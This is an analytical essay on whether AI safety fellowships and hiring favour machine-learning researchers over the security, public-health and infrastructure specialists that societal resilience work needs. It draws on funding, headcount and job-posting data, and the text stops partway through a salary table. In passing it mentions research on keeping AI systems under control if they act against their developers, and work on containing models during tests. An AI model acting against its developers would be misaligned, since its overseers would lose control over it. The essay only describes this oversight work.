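# Talent and disciplinary mismatch between AI safety pipelines and resilience work

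## What is resilience work, and how small is it?

AI safety studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, and how to prevent it. Most of its effort goes into the AI systems themselves. Researchers test what a model can do, train it to refuse dangerous requests, or try to work out what happens inside it. A smaller part of the field, usually called resilience work, prepares hospitals, water companies, laboratories and the public for when a model's safeguards fail, or when somebody uses a model that never had any.

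AI safety trains most of its newcomers as researchers, mainly in machine learning. Resilience work also needs security engineers, public-health experts, people who run power and water systems, and people who can get new measures working inside institutions with other priorities. So AI safety may do little resilience work because it trains the wrong people for it. Testing this requires defining resilience work and estimating how much of it exists, which is the harder task.

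### Work outside the model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines a society's resilience as its ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from general-purpose AI. Resilience work is whatever helps society do those four things.

Resistance lowers the chance or severity of a shock before it comes. In biological defence, companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is before shipping. Absorption keeps essential functions going during the shock. A hospital under cyberattack can cut off the infected part of its network while backup equipment keeps the wards running. Recovery restores normal life. After a convincing fake video has spread, a broadcaster or public body can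 notify the people who saw it and publish a correction. Adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage, as when insurers charge less to organisations that have prepared. A single measure can serve several of these purposes. Nearly all the examples that Bengio and colleagues give come from older practice against threats that did not involve AI, and they found little evidence on how well any of them works when AI is involved.

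Spear-phishing shows how resilience work differs from work on models. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* considers an AI system that can write and send convincing spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim. The developer could train the system to refuse, monitor what users ask of it, or not release it, all of which change the model or restrict access to it. Resilience work assumes that a fraudster has such a system anyway. Legislators and police can make the fraud riskier to attempt (avoidance, in the essay's terms). Email providers can improve their spam filters, and public campaigns can make people warier (defence). Insurance or compensation can limit the damage if a victim still loses a password and then some savings (remedy).

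The same essay gives three reasons to doubt that making models safe will be enough. Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more people will be able to build dangerous ones. Users can strip the safeguards from many models at little cost, especially when developers publish the underlying files. Removing some dangerous abilities would also hurt defenders, because a model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair them as well as those who exploit them. The essay draws a parallel with cars. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept rising and cars had not become slower. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving account for much of the decline.

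Funders define resilience work differently, which affects any measurement of its size. In Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks*, resilience is the last of three layers of defence, after prevention and response, and covers the period when a dangerous system is already loose. Yet the list of measures includes mechanisms for shutting down AI systems and bans on using AI to control nuclear weapons. The shutdown mechanisms are work on AI systems by the definition above. A philanthropist using the Founders Pledge list would count more projects as resilience than one following Bengio and colleagues.

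However resilience work is defined, much of it depends on having the right people in place. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess how ready a country is for AI-related harm. It separates vulnerability (the background conditions that expose a society to harm) from coping capacity (what it can do in the immediate aftermath) and adaptive capacity (the policies that reduce risk over years). The suggested indicators of coping capacity include the availability of cybersecurity professionals and of specialists in chemical and biological threats, and the extent of specialised training for medics and emergency responders. For adaptive capacity, they include the longer-term supply of new cybersecurity staff. None of the indicators in the paper's summary counts machine-learning researchers. A trial of the framework on Australia found gaps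 in medical stockpiles, the screening of biological purchases, preparedness training and everyday security practice in government, which are mostly the work of people who run operations.

### The field and its talent pipeline

The AI safety field consists of university groups, nonprofit organisations, a few government institutes and the safety teams inside AI companies. People usually enter it through a talent pipeline, a sequence of courses, fellowships and first jobs. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation founded in 2022, runs introductory courses. Many people then do a fellowship, a selective and usually paid programme of weeks or months in which a mentor prepares them for a job in the field. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, keeps a job board for those ready to apply. Along the way, people acquire what employers call context, meaning familiarity with the field's arguments,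 organisations and vocabulary. BlueDot also offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who want to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a platform for public grant proposals.

The resilience portfolio consists of the resilience projects that the same funders and organisations also pay for or run. This excludes a great deal. A bank's security team and a city's vaccination clinic may both make society more resilient to AI-related harm, but they aren't part of the portfolio because nobody in AI safety pays for or runs them.

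### Money, people and projects

One can measure the portfolio in dollars, full-time staff or projects. No large funder publishes a total for resilience as Bengio and colleagues use the term, so each measure has to come from a related category.

The funding category closest to resilience work is biosecurity. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its biosecurity grants were $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 up to September. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding were $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and a projected $1 billion or more for the whole of 2026. Biosecurity funding has grown about fivefold in two years but is still roughly a sixth of the AI funding. In 2026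 Coefficient Giving approved a single grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI with human intentions, which is about as much as all its biosecurity grants that year up to September.

Other funders lean further towards AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended for funding that year. About $29.4 million of $34.2 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and only $161,000 to other work on global catastrophes. The analysis is rough, since it assigns each organisation to one or two causes based on its website and takes the midpoint between a strict count and a generous one. But the gaps are far too large to be the result of sorting errors.

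The expected figures for the whole field in the Manifund digest, as of 1 November 2026, add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, against roughly $570 million in 2025. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Adding biosecurity funding to that total gives a crude range for the portfolio of between 7 and 14 per cent of all the money for AI safety and biosecurity together. The low end counts only Coefficient's $150 million. The high end adds the more than $130 million in grants that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising in mid-2026, according to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*, though that sum also covers model safety and AI's effects on young people.

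That range could be too high or too low. It may be too high because some biosecurity grants would make sense in a world without AI. It may be too low because grants for cyber defence or public information are counted in the AI totals, and nobody outside the funders can separate them. The publicly reported sums labelled as resilience funding are modest. Bengio and colleagues mention a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, and seed grants from the UK's AI Security Institute worth up to £4 million in all. They compare known resilience spending with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024, but all AI safety spending is small by that comparison, including spending on areas that nobody calls neglected.

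The number of people is harder still to establish. Most discussion relies on one figure, that about 160 people in the world work full-time on existential biological risk, meaning the risk of a biological catastrophe that ends humanity or comes close. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* introduces the figure with "it's estimated" and doesn't say who estimated it. The figure comes from *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, a 2026 post by a member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, who presents it as a rough personal count. The count excludes anyone who works on biosecurity for only part of their job and anyone whose work helps with existential risk only incidentally. It includes everybody at organisations squarely focused on that risk, even staff who care more about ordinary epidemics.

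Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads that team, gave an earlier number in August 2025, when he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. The two counts define the field differently, and "fewer than 100" was a remark in conversation, so comparing them doesn't show that the workforce grew by more than half within a year or so. They are also not independent, since both come from one team at one funder. That team probably knows the field better than anyone, and it was recruiting on both occasions.

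As of September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations focused on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Some 600 of them did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The 2025 figure omits many academics who do safety research without using the label, and looser definitions give a few thousand. Using the strict figure, the 160 biosecurity workers equal about one for every seven people in AI safety, which is close to the ratio of Coefficient's spending. Not all of the 160 do resilience work in response to AI. For instance, about ten people work full-time on mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. That danger would exist without AI, even if AI brings it nearer. Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for cyber defence or public information, so the best-known headcount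 covers only one of the three areas in the examples above.

Counting projects works worst of all, because a project can be almost any size. The AI Security Institute's £4 million for seed grants would pay for 20 projects if every grant were the maximum of £200,000. *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* lists ten that still need someone to lead them. Founders Pledge gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to threats from advanced AI. That would count as one project, and so would the private stockpile of 30 million reusable respirators for essential workers that Snyder-Beattie described to Wiblin, at a cost of $150 million to $300 million.

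### When ordinary protection counts

All of these figures exclude ordinary security and public-health work. If that work is included, resilience is much larger than AI safety. US spending on biodefence is about $27 billion in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019, according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, which also cites an April 2024 estimate of $130 billion a year for work against disease outbreaks worldwide. The US figure alone is about 180 times Coefficient's biosecurity grants up to September, and more than ten times the total that the funders in Manifund's digest expect to spend on AI safety this year.

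Company money has a similar effect in cyber defence. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical help to protect essential services, starting with operators in the United States (*OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, The Straits Times, 2026). Counting that commitment as part of AI safety's portfolio makes the portfolio several times larger. The commitment is partly in kind, from a company that sells the tools, and it is hard to say what a water utility would pay for the same help elsewhere.

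The narrow boundary leaves out ordinary work that protects against AI-related harm. A login that requires a second proof of identity, for example, stops many attackers whether or not a model wrote their code. But a large public budget, which the wide boundary counts, can still miss the case that people in AI safety worry about most. According to 80,000 Hours, work aimed at the most catastrophic pandemics remains especially neglected within the $130 billion. The wide boundary also shows that the relevant occupations are not rare, since work that employs them already receives $27 billion a year. If they are missing from AI safety's projects, the explanation must lie in how people move between those occupations and AI safety, or in whether the projects have a place for them.

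### The mismatch hypothesis

The suspicion from the beginning of this section can now take a more exact form. The mismatch hypothesis holds that the resilience portfolio is small because AI safety's pipelines produce people from the wrong disciplines. It has four links:

1. The pipelines produce mainly researchers.
2. Resilience work needs other occupations.
3. Specialists in those occupations do not reach the work by another route.
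4. Their absence limits the work, more than a lack of money, of posts or of authority to act.

The hypothesis holds only if all four links do. If enough security engineers and epidemiologists arrive directly from industry and public health, it doesn't matter what the fellowships teach. If researchers can learn the work in a few months, or can hire contractors for the technical parts, there was no disciplinary mismatch to begin with. The last link, that the shortage of specialists keeps the portfolio small, is the causal claim and the easiest to overlook. A portfolio can be short of specialists and still be small for another reason. Someone who thinks each link is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should give the whole chain only about a 41 per cent chance.

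The mismatch might also be only a partial explanation. It might hold back cyber defence but not biosecurity, or account for some of the shortfall in every area, so it helps to ask about particular projects before the whole portfolio.

### How to find the binding constraint

Economists call an input the binding constraint when more of it would raise output and more of the other inputs would not. Take an imaginary programme that helps small water companies restore their control systems after a cyberattack. Each company needs one engineer, $200,000 and the consent of its own management. If E is the number of engineers, M the budget in dollars and C the number of companies that consent, the programme can serve

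min(E, M / 200,000, C)

companies. With ten engineers, $8 million and six willing companies, it serves six. Training another hundred engineers would change nothing, and neither would doubling the budget, until more managers say yes. Real inputs are less rigid than this, because money can buy recruitment or persuade a reluctant manager. The logic survives all the same: what matters is the effect of a little more of each input from where things stand now.

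Nobody can run that experiment on the whole portfolio, but each constraint tends to produce different signs. Unfilled funded posts suggest a shortage of people, while qualified applicants who cannot find posts suggest a shortage of money. If a team has both staff and funds but still cannot get its measure into use, the likely obstacle is authority or demand, meaning that no one with the power to adopt the measure has a duty to do so, or wants it enough.

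Vacancies and rejections can be misleading evidence of whether a field lacks people or money. A post may stay empty because the salary is too low, in which case a shortage of money looks like a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving evidently thinks pay matters, since it encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries. Projects that nobody has founded advertise no vacancies, so a field can have few job listings and still severely lack founders. Rejected applicants are evidence of a money shortage only if they could have done the job.

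Claims that people are scarce also don't specify which people. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that its fields have more promising projects than people to work on them, and *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* calls people the primary constraint. Both statements seem to fit the mismatch hypothesis. But the second piece adds that a good biosecurity operator needs no background in biology, and *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* says that technical expertise and credentials are "rarely the binding constraint on progress". Its author finds commitment, sound judgement and the ability to get things done scarce instead. These are recruiting appeals, so their authors have reason not to discourage people without a biology degree. Still, if they are right, biosecurity lacks generalists who can run a project whatever their training, and more epidemiologists would not help much.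 Snyder-Beattie's own hiring list from August 2025 fits neither account neatly, since it included entrepreneurs and policymakers but also global-health specialists and experts in manufacturing and logistics.

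## How do fellowships turn newcomers into researchers?

The first claim in the mismatch hypothesis is that AI safety's pipelines produce mainly researchers. Much of this can be checked, because the training programmes publish their projects, their admission tests and some of their results. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes, describe an established route into research that runs from a BlueDot course through ARENA, SPAR and MATS to a junior research job. They say that people who would rather run projects or organisations have no comparable route. They had a reason to stress this gap, because they wrote this in April 2026 to announce a residency for those people.

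### From a first course to a first job

A BlueDot course gives a computer science student who wants to work on the dangers of advanced AI some of the context that employers ask for. Finishing the course shows interest but reveals little about whether the student could do the work.

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a machine-learning engineering boot camp where participants write and train neural networks and practise techniques for examining them. MATS recommends it to applicants who need stronger technical skills. Graduates can run experiments on a model but have had little practice in deciding which ones are worth doing.

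Newcomers can begin at SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a part-time remote programme in which they spend three months helping a mentor with a research project. According to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, mentors typically have about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student. SPAR's *Advice for applying* warns that mentors often want a very specific skill, such as economics or a certain programming language, and that brilliant applicants without it may get no offers. The most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications. A successful student leaves with a finished piece of research, a chance to present it to AI safety organisations, and a mentor who can write a reference.

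MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is full-time and more prestigious. Fellows spend about ten weeks, mostly in Berkeley, on a project under a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. They receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing and free housing. Applying takes a lot of work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on an application that did not lead to an offer: four on the general form, 13 on questions from individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test (a sample of the job).

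In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that mentors thought 77 per cent of the fellows they assessed could produce a paper for a top conference, 41 per cent could get an offer from an AI safety team, and 16 per cent could found an organisation within a year. These figures are old, and they are forecasts by the people who taught the fellows. Still, mentors expected a conference paper more often than either of the other outcomes.

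Few people seem to go through every stage of fellowship in order. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine late-stage fellowships, meaning those that might lead straight to a job. Only 12.4 per cent had done another AI safety fellowship first. Among the 218 from MATS, the share was 15.1 per cent, and Clay found just 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR and seven between MATS and ARENA. People often leave junior programmes off LinkedIn, so the true numbers are probably higher. Even so, working up through the programmes looks more like advice to students than the route most fellows took. Never having heard of ARENA does not by itself disqualify a security engineer, and whom the late-stage programmes choose matters more than whether applicants have done the earlier ones.

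### Places for researchers and for everyone else

Kairos and Constellation counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to take between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026. They found roughly seven fellowships for all other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows in total. That makes seven or eight research fellows for every fellow of another kind. An August 2025 count listed more than 20 programmes, only three of them for people who did not want to do research. The earlier count covered only full-time programmes, so the rise from three to seven may owe as much to different definitions as to new programmes.

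"Research" in these counts includes policy work, such as comparing export-control laws. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed about three years of writing on the field's hiring needs and identified 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy alone. That is hard to reconcile with a total of about 20 for all research, unless the two lists use different inclusion criteria. Zurek's best guess is that the policy programmes produce fellows in the mid-hundreds each year. If that and the overall figure are both about right, roughly 1,500 to 2,000 people a year are training in technical research.

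Fellows outnumber the 1,100 people who worked full-time at AI safety organisations in September 2025 by about two to one. This overstates the relative size of the research training system, because many fellows are part-time and some do two programmes, but the system is still large compared with the field it serves. Kairos and Constellation estimate that a few hundred people now do non-research work in AI safety, against a few thousand researchers. On those rough numbers, the fellowships keep the field's ratio of researchers to other workers about the same.

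Fellowship places are hard to get. MATS accepts between 4 and 7 per cent of applicants, although yeedrag heard that the rate was 8 per cent for the winter 2026 round. Pivotal, another research fellowship, reports a rate of 3.5 per cent in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* Zurek found rates below 3 per cent at many programmes.

These rates are per application, and one person may send several. If 1,000 people each applied to five fellowships, and every fellowship accepted 4 per cent of applications, the fellowships would make 200 offers. If nobody got two, a fifth of the applicants would end up with a place. Zurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so a shortage of places does not fully explain the low rates. Some programmes receive thousands of applications per round, which leaves little time for each. Even the best selection methods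 predict job performance only moderately well, so programmes must be turning away some people who would have done well.

### Where fellows end up

MATS reports that 75 per cent of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Zurek cites an earlier figure of 80 per cent for those who took part before 2025, 10 per cent of whom had founded an AI safety organisation. Over 80 per cent of the first cohort of Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month programme in Berkeley, work full-time in AI safety. Clay's figure across the nine fellowships is about 80 per cent.

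Clay's number deserves less weight than its agreement with the others suggests. Clay produced it quickly, used AI tools to extract the data, and judged by eye whether each job was in AI safety. People who have left the field may also be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. Zurek suspects the true average is lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

None of these figures has a comparison group. Selective programmes admit people who are already able and keen, many of whom would have found work in the field anyway. Zurek cites a 2024 report by MATS that points to a significant effect on careers, but Clay lists the effect of fellowships in general as an open question. Clay also found that 11.1 per cent of fellows went on to another fellowship, which could mean that some people need six months to change careers, or that they could not find a job after three months.

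The headline figures don't give people's occupations, which is the bigger problem for the mismatch hypothesis. A former fellow who runs an organisation and one who trains models both count as successes. One who left to secure a water company's network would probably count as a loss to the field, despite doing resilience work. Kairos and Constellation say fellows from research programmes rarely move into non-research roles, but they call their evidence anecdotal.

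### Why the programmes favour researchers

Mentors largely decide who gets in. MATS divides its places into streams, each with its own mentors and research agenda. Mentors rank the applicants to their stream, and a matching process combines these rankings with the applicants' preferences. In an earlier round, MATS told applicants that answers to mentors' questions and previous research experience would count most.

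A mentor with ten weeks to finish a project has good reason to pick someone who already knows the methods, but this can exclude people who know the subject. In MATS's *Asymmetric Security* stream, one mentor used to investigate large data breaches, and another works on AI for incident response, which means containing cyberattacks and repairing the damage. Yet the essential requirement for fellows was experience implementing evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A breach investigator without that experience would not have qualified.

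If mentors pick people who can do their kind of work, the choice of mentors largely determines what kind of people the programme trains. Astra lists 11 mentors for its empirical stream. Five work at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they act against their developers' wishes, and only one comes from a biosecurity organisation. The selection rules and mentor lists are on record, but there is no account of the people mentors rejected, so nobody can tell how often capable specialists are turned away.

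Admission tests also favor applicants with technical skills. Applicants to MATS's Empirical track, its largest, take one or two standard assessments of technical skill and of research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. The coding test takes three to five hours. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* requires strong Python programming and includes a coding test. In 2025, one MATS stream, led by the researcher Neel Nanda, set a work test of about 12 hours of research, according to MATS.

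But MATS applicants in security, biosecurity and the other non-empirical tracks skip the standard assessments and go straight to the mentors' questions, so a coding test cannot explain why a hospital security engineer fails to get into the security track. Every applicant does take a 20-minute reasoning test, which covers numbers, probability and spatial problems and needs no special preparation.

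Critics of the pipeline argue more broadly that selecting for research ability wastes other talent. A fellowship that picks the best 50 researchers from 1,000 applicants may turn away many of the 50 who are best at getting a new measure adopted inside an institution. If the two abilities are unrelated, only two or three people will be in both groups, and the fellowship will turn away about 47 of the 50 best implementers, whereas it will turn away none if the abilities always go together. The true number lies somewhere between, and nobody appears to have measured it. The critics add that some fellows later run organisations or lobby governments, which takes abilities they weren't selected for.

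An experienced hiring manager in the field defends starting with researchers. In their experience, a technical person can learn to manage people, but a manager without technical training rarely learns enough to set a research team's priorities. This reasoning suits a team that studies AI models. It applies less well to a project to restore a utility's control systems after an attack, because the utility's engineers are the ones with the technical knowledge that takes years to acquire.

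Fellowships also help people prove to employers that they share the field's aims. Zurek counts this among their main benefits, and adds that people without research skills are unlikely to get in and so lack this proof. Constellation's Astra fellowship applies a similar standard. For its strategy and governance stream, Constellation looks for junior people such as MATS alumni, and for mid-career professionals who have had meaningful exposure to AI safety, for example through fellowships such as Pivotal or ERA in Cambridge. A national-security lawyer with 15 years of experience might therefore need to complete one fellowship to qualify for another. Applicants to the empirical stream must supply two references, and Constellation encourages them to include one from its own network.

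It is less clear what a fellowship proves. The same hiring manager sets a low bar for commitment and thinks MATS helps instead because reviewers know the programme and can recognise somebody who did well there. The manager recalled four recruits with less conventional backgrounds, and thought two or three of them might have been rejected if the reviewer had missed what made them stand out. If that is typical, a specialist's handicap is often an unfamiliar CV, which is easier to overcome than a lack of conviction. So far the evidence consists of admission criteria and testimony. A proper test would send employers matched applications, with and without a fellowship, and compare how many got interviews.

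The idea that visible routes shape what newcomers want has the least evidence. Kairos and Constellation believe that research fellowships draw people who are open to several careers into research. They point to Pathfinder, one of the few programmes for people who might build up the field as organisers, where the vast majority of fellows still intend to become researchers. But Zurek notes that most university group organisers study computer science or a related subject. Technical jobs also tend to pay better. For both reasons, these organisers might choose research whatever programmes existed.

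A new residency for generalists, announced by Kairos and Constellation, may help answer this question. It had room for 15 to 30 people and ran from June to August 2026. The organisers hope to place most of the participants seeking jobs within a year, so the results will not be known until 2027. Even good results would mainly apply to people who have not yet settled on an occupation. A 45-year-old water engineer will not become a machine-learning researcher just because the route is clear, but seeing 20 research fellowships might persuade the engineer that AI safety only needs researchers.

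### Security and biosecurity inside the research fellowships

The research fellowships are open to subjects that resilience work needs. SPAR added biosecurity in spring 2026, and MATS launched a biosecurity track that autumn. The track is so new that MATS's 75 per cent figure includes nobody who went through it.

Not all security or biosecurity work counts as resilience work, which protects society from AI-related harm through measures outside AI systems. A biosecurity fellow may spend ten weeks testing what a chatbot knows about viruses, and a security fellow may spend the same time protecting an AI company's servers. The table separates such projects from resilience projects, based on the programmes' published descriptions.

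| | MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, winter 2027 | SPAR, spring 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All named streams or projects | 56 | 137 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 13 |
| Biosecurity outside AI systems | 3 | 11 |
| Computer and AI security | 4 | 22 |
| Security outside AI systems | 0 | 2 |

Seven of the nine biosecurity streams at MATS also belong to its Empirical track. Four of the nine mainly test AI models or measure how much the models help people with dangerous biology. The *SecureBio AI* stream, for instance, builds threat models of biological misuse and benchmarks of the risk. A fifth stream assesses which dangerous technologies AI might enable and when, and a sixth is open to any computational problem in biosecurity. The other three work on defences: screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting pathogens that ordinary methods would miss, and physical protection such as respirators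 and shelters.

The stream on physical protection comes closest to the work of the missing occupations. Its fellows study how to stockpile and distribute protective equipment, and its mentors want people who will contact companies and build prototypes. The mentors say a background in engineering or the physical sciences may help but isn't required. People from public health, epidemiology and biosafety are welcome in the track as a whole, and MATS tells applicants that their reasoning matters more than their credentials. An epidemiologist can therefore get in, but has to produce a paper, a test, a prototype or a policy analysis by the end. Getting a hospital to buy and store respirators would come after the fellowship, if at all.

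Security shows the opposite pattern. Applicants to MATS's *Systems Security* track need deep expertise in a field such as security engineering, cryptography or chip design, while machine-learning expertise is a bonus. Past fellows have come from government security work and from the security teams of technology companies. This contradicts the simplest version of the first link, since a leading AI safety fellowship does recruit from one of the occupations that resilience work is supposed to lack. However, the fellows then work on protecting AI itself. They look for ways that information could leak from data-centre hardware, help to build a prototype data centre that could keep out a hostile state, or work out how to verify what AI chips are doing. Preventing the theft of a model falls outside resilience work because it restricts access to the model, even though it may well prevent a disaster.

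In autumn 2026 the track also listed a partial exception, a stream run by the investment organisation Halcyon, which backs new products and organisations in AI safety, biosecurity and critical cybersecurity. Fellows in that stream choose their own direction, so one could decide to build something for hospitals or power companies.

SPAR separates the two subjects even more sharply. Eleven of its 13 biosecurity projects are not about the safety of AI models, but six of those 11 are policy studies, such as one on how China screens orders for synthetic genes. A few others are more practical. One aims to build a prototype that detects unfamiliar viruses in sequencing data for an early-warning system. In another, participants look for places where cleaner air would do most to slow a pandemic and begin persuading the people who could provide it.

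Of the 22 SPAR projects on AI security or cyber risk, only two are mainly about defending something other than an AI system. One of these, a borderline case, uses language models to repair weaknesses in widely used open-source software, chosen because AI development depends on it. The second studies fraudulent messages written with AI and develops personalised spam filters, scam alerts and support for vulnerable people. Most of the rest deal with attacks on models, secure data centres or ways to verify agreements about AI. Two projects that SPAR lists under AI strategy and policy are also relevant to resilience. One examines which capacities governments and infrastructure operators would need if prevention failed, and the other designs safeguards against loss of control over AI in critical infrastructure.

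The smaller fellowships offer less in biosecurity and security. Astra's two main streams have no dedicated place for either, although a 2025 advertisement for Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* listed AI security engineering as an area of work. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, ERA will take 30 to 35 fellows in winter 2027, in technical AI safety, AI governance and technical AI governance. It runs a separate biosecurity fellowship for people from biology, public health and policy as well as machine learning (ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship*).

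Adding the two strategy projects to SPAR's total gives 15 out of 137, or 11 per cent. At MATS, the three streams on biological defences make up about 5 per cent. Projects and streams differ in size, and a stricter reader would exclude several of SPAR's policy studies, but both shares are close to the 7 to 14 per cent of money that goes to the resilience portfolio on the crude estimate above. This similarity is consistent with the mismatch hypothesis, in which little resilience work gets done because few people train for it. It is equally consistent with the reverse, in which a small field trains few people because a fellowship can offer a project only if somebody is available to mentor it.

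SPAR's biosecurity mentors come from organisations that already employ people to work on biological threats, such as SecureBio, Blueprint Biosecurity and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. No mentor on its list of 137 projects gives a hospital, water company or power company as an affiliation.

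## Whom do AI labs and safety organisations hire?

Training mostly researchers makes sense if employers mostly want researchers. The 80,000 Hours job board is the fullest public record of whom employers want to hire. One analyst obtained its records and reviewed all 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026, which came from 540 organisations.

### Three years of job adverts

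Staff at 80,000 Hours tag each posting with the main skills it calls for, usually one to three. Research was the most common tag, on 43 per cent of postings, followed by policy on 24.4 per cent and software engineering on 20.7 per cent. Information security, which means protecting computers and data from intruders, was on 18.7 per cent. Operations was on 19.2 per cent, but staff counted strategy jobs as operations until mid-2024, and a rough correction lowers this to about 15 per cent.

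As in the fellowship figures, research here includes policy research as well as machine-learning research. Of the 1,571 postings with a research tag, 414 also had a policy tag, 362 a software engineering tag and 192 an information security tag.

The mix of skills depends heavily on the type of employer. In the table, "AI labs" are the companies that build leading AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. A dash means the analyst gave no figure.

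| Share of postings with each tag | All | AI labs | Nonprofits | Public institutions | Universities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of postings | 3,654 | 645 | 440 | 386 | 229 |
| Research | 43.0% | 37.1% | 46.6% | 48.2% | 85.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14.0% | 29.8% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | – | 23.6% | – |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | – | – | 19.7% |

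Nonprofits' hiring most closely matches what the fellowships produce. The three most common tags on their postings were research, policy and outreach, with outreach on 21 per cent. Public institutions look research-heavy mainly because of one employer, the UK's AI Security Institute, which placed 215 of their 386 postings. Without it, the policy share rises to 75 per cent and the research share falls to 40 per cent. Across all kinds of employer, 349 postings were for directors, heads, founders and similar leadership roles. Of these, 52.4 per cent had a management tag and only 8.6 per cent had a research tag.

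More than half of the postings fall outside the four groups. The analyst first tried sorting employers with an AI model, but it misclassified many private companies as nonprofits, so the analyst switched to simple rules, such as looking for "university" in the employer's name. These rules left many small companies without a group.

The 80,000 Hours job board is also a selective sample of jobs. According to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, its staff try to list only jobs that could form part of a career reducing the largest risks from AI, and they admit some of their judgements must be wrong. They also work closely with other nonprofits, so they may find good jobs there more easily than in companies or governments.

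### Security staff at the labs

AI labs placed more adverts for information security (314) than for research (239), and only 52 of the security adverts also had a research tag. These figures complicate the view, sometimes held by people who worry about the small size of resilience work, that the labs are to blame for drawing talented people into machine-learning research. Anthropic, the largest advertiser among the labs, had shares of 45.5 per cent for security and 39.1 per cent for research, but the pattern isn't peculiar to it. Labs accounted for less than a fifth of all postings on the board but 46 per cent of those in information security. Among all other employers, about 12 per cent of postings had a security tag.

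The labs do want people from one of the occupations that resilience work needs, though it doesn't follow that half of the people they hire are security engineers. The research group Epoch AI looked at all the labs' vacancies and found that sales and related work was the largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Within about a year, its share had grown from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI and from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic. A board devoted to reducing risk has little reason to list sales jobs, or research jobs that aim only to make models more capable. Security jobs fit its purpose, since a thief who copies a dangerous model also escapes the developer's controls on it. The labs may therefore pull far more people into machine learning than the board's figures indicate. The figures do show, however, that researchers are not the only people the labs compete for.

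Anthropic and OpenAI have recently advertised for security engineers. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) is for a job on the team that protects employees' laptops, phones and accounts, and the company data that passes through them. Its *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) is for work on access to training systems and the encryption of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* covers data centres, computing clusters, and the routes by which someone could reach model weights or users' data.

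All three jobs protect the company's own systems, so they fall outside resilience work as defined here. Three adverts are a small sample, and the information security tag doesn't show whose systems an engineer will defend. Some lab staff must work on other people's security, at least to deliver the help OpenAI has promised to operators of essential services. But nothing in the adverts suggests that most of the recruits will do this.

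### What a security engineer costs

If labs and resilience employers want the same engineers, who gets them will depend partly on pay. EBMUD's *Senior Information Technology Engineer, IT Security (IT/OT Firewall Administration)* (2026) is a job at a water utility in Oakland, California, across the bay from Anthropic's San Francisco office. The engineer protects the office network and the separate network that controls the utility's physical equipment. City of El Paso's *Cybersecurity Engineer* (2026) is a similar job at the Texas city's water utility.

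Safety nonprofits hire security engineers too. METR, in Berkeley, tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities, which involves running unreleased models on its own computers. The person hired for its *Platform Engineer, Application Security* role would build the barriers that contain those models during a test.

| Employer | Security job | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---:|
| METR | Test platform and AI agents | $328,000–$579,000 |
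| Anthropic | Model weights and training systems | $405,000–$485,000 |
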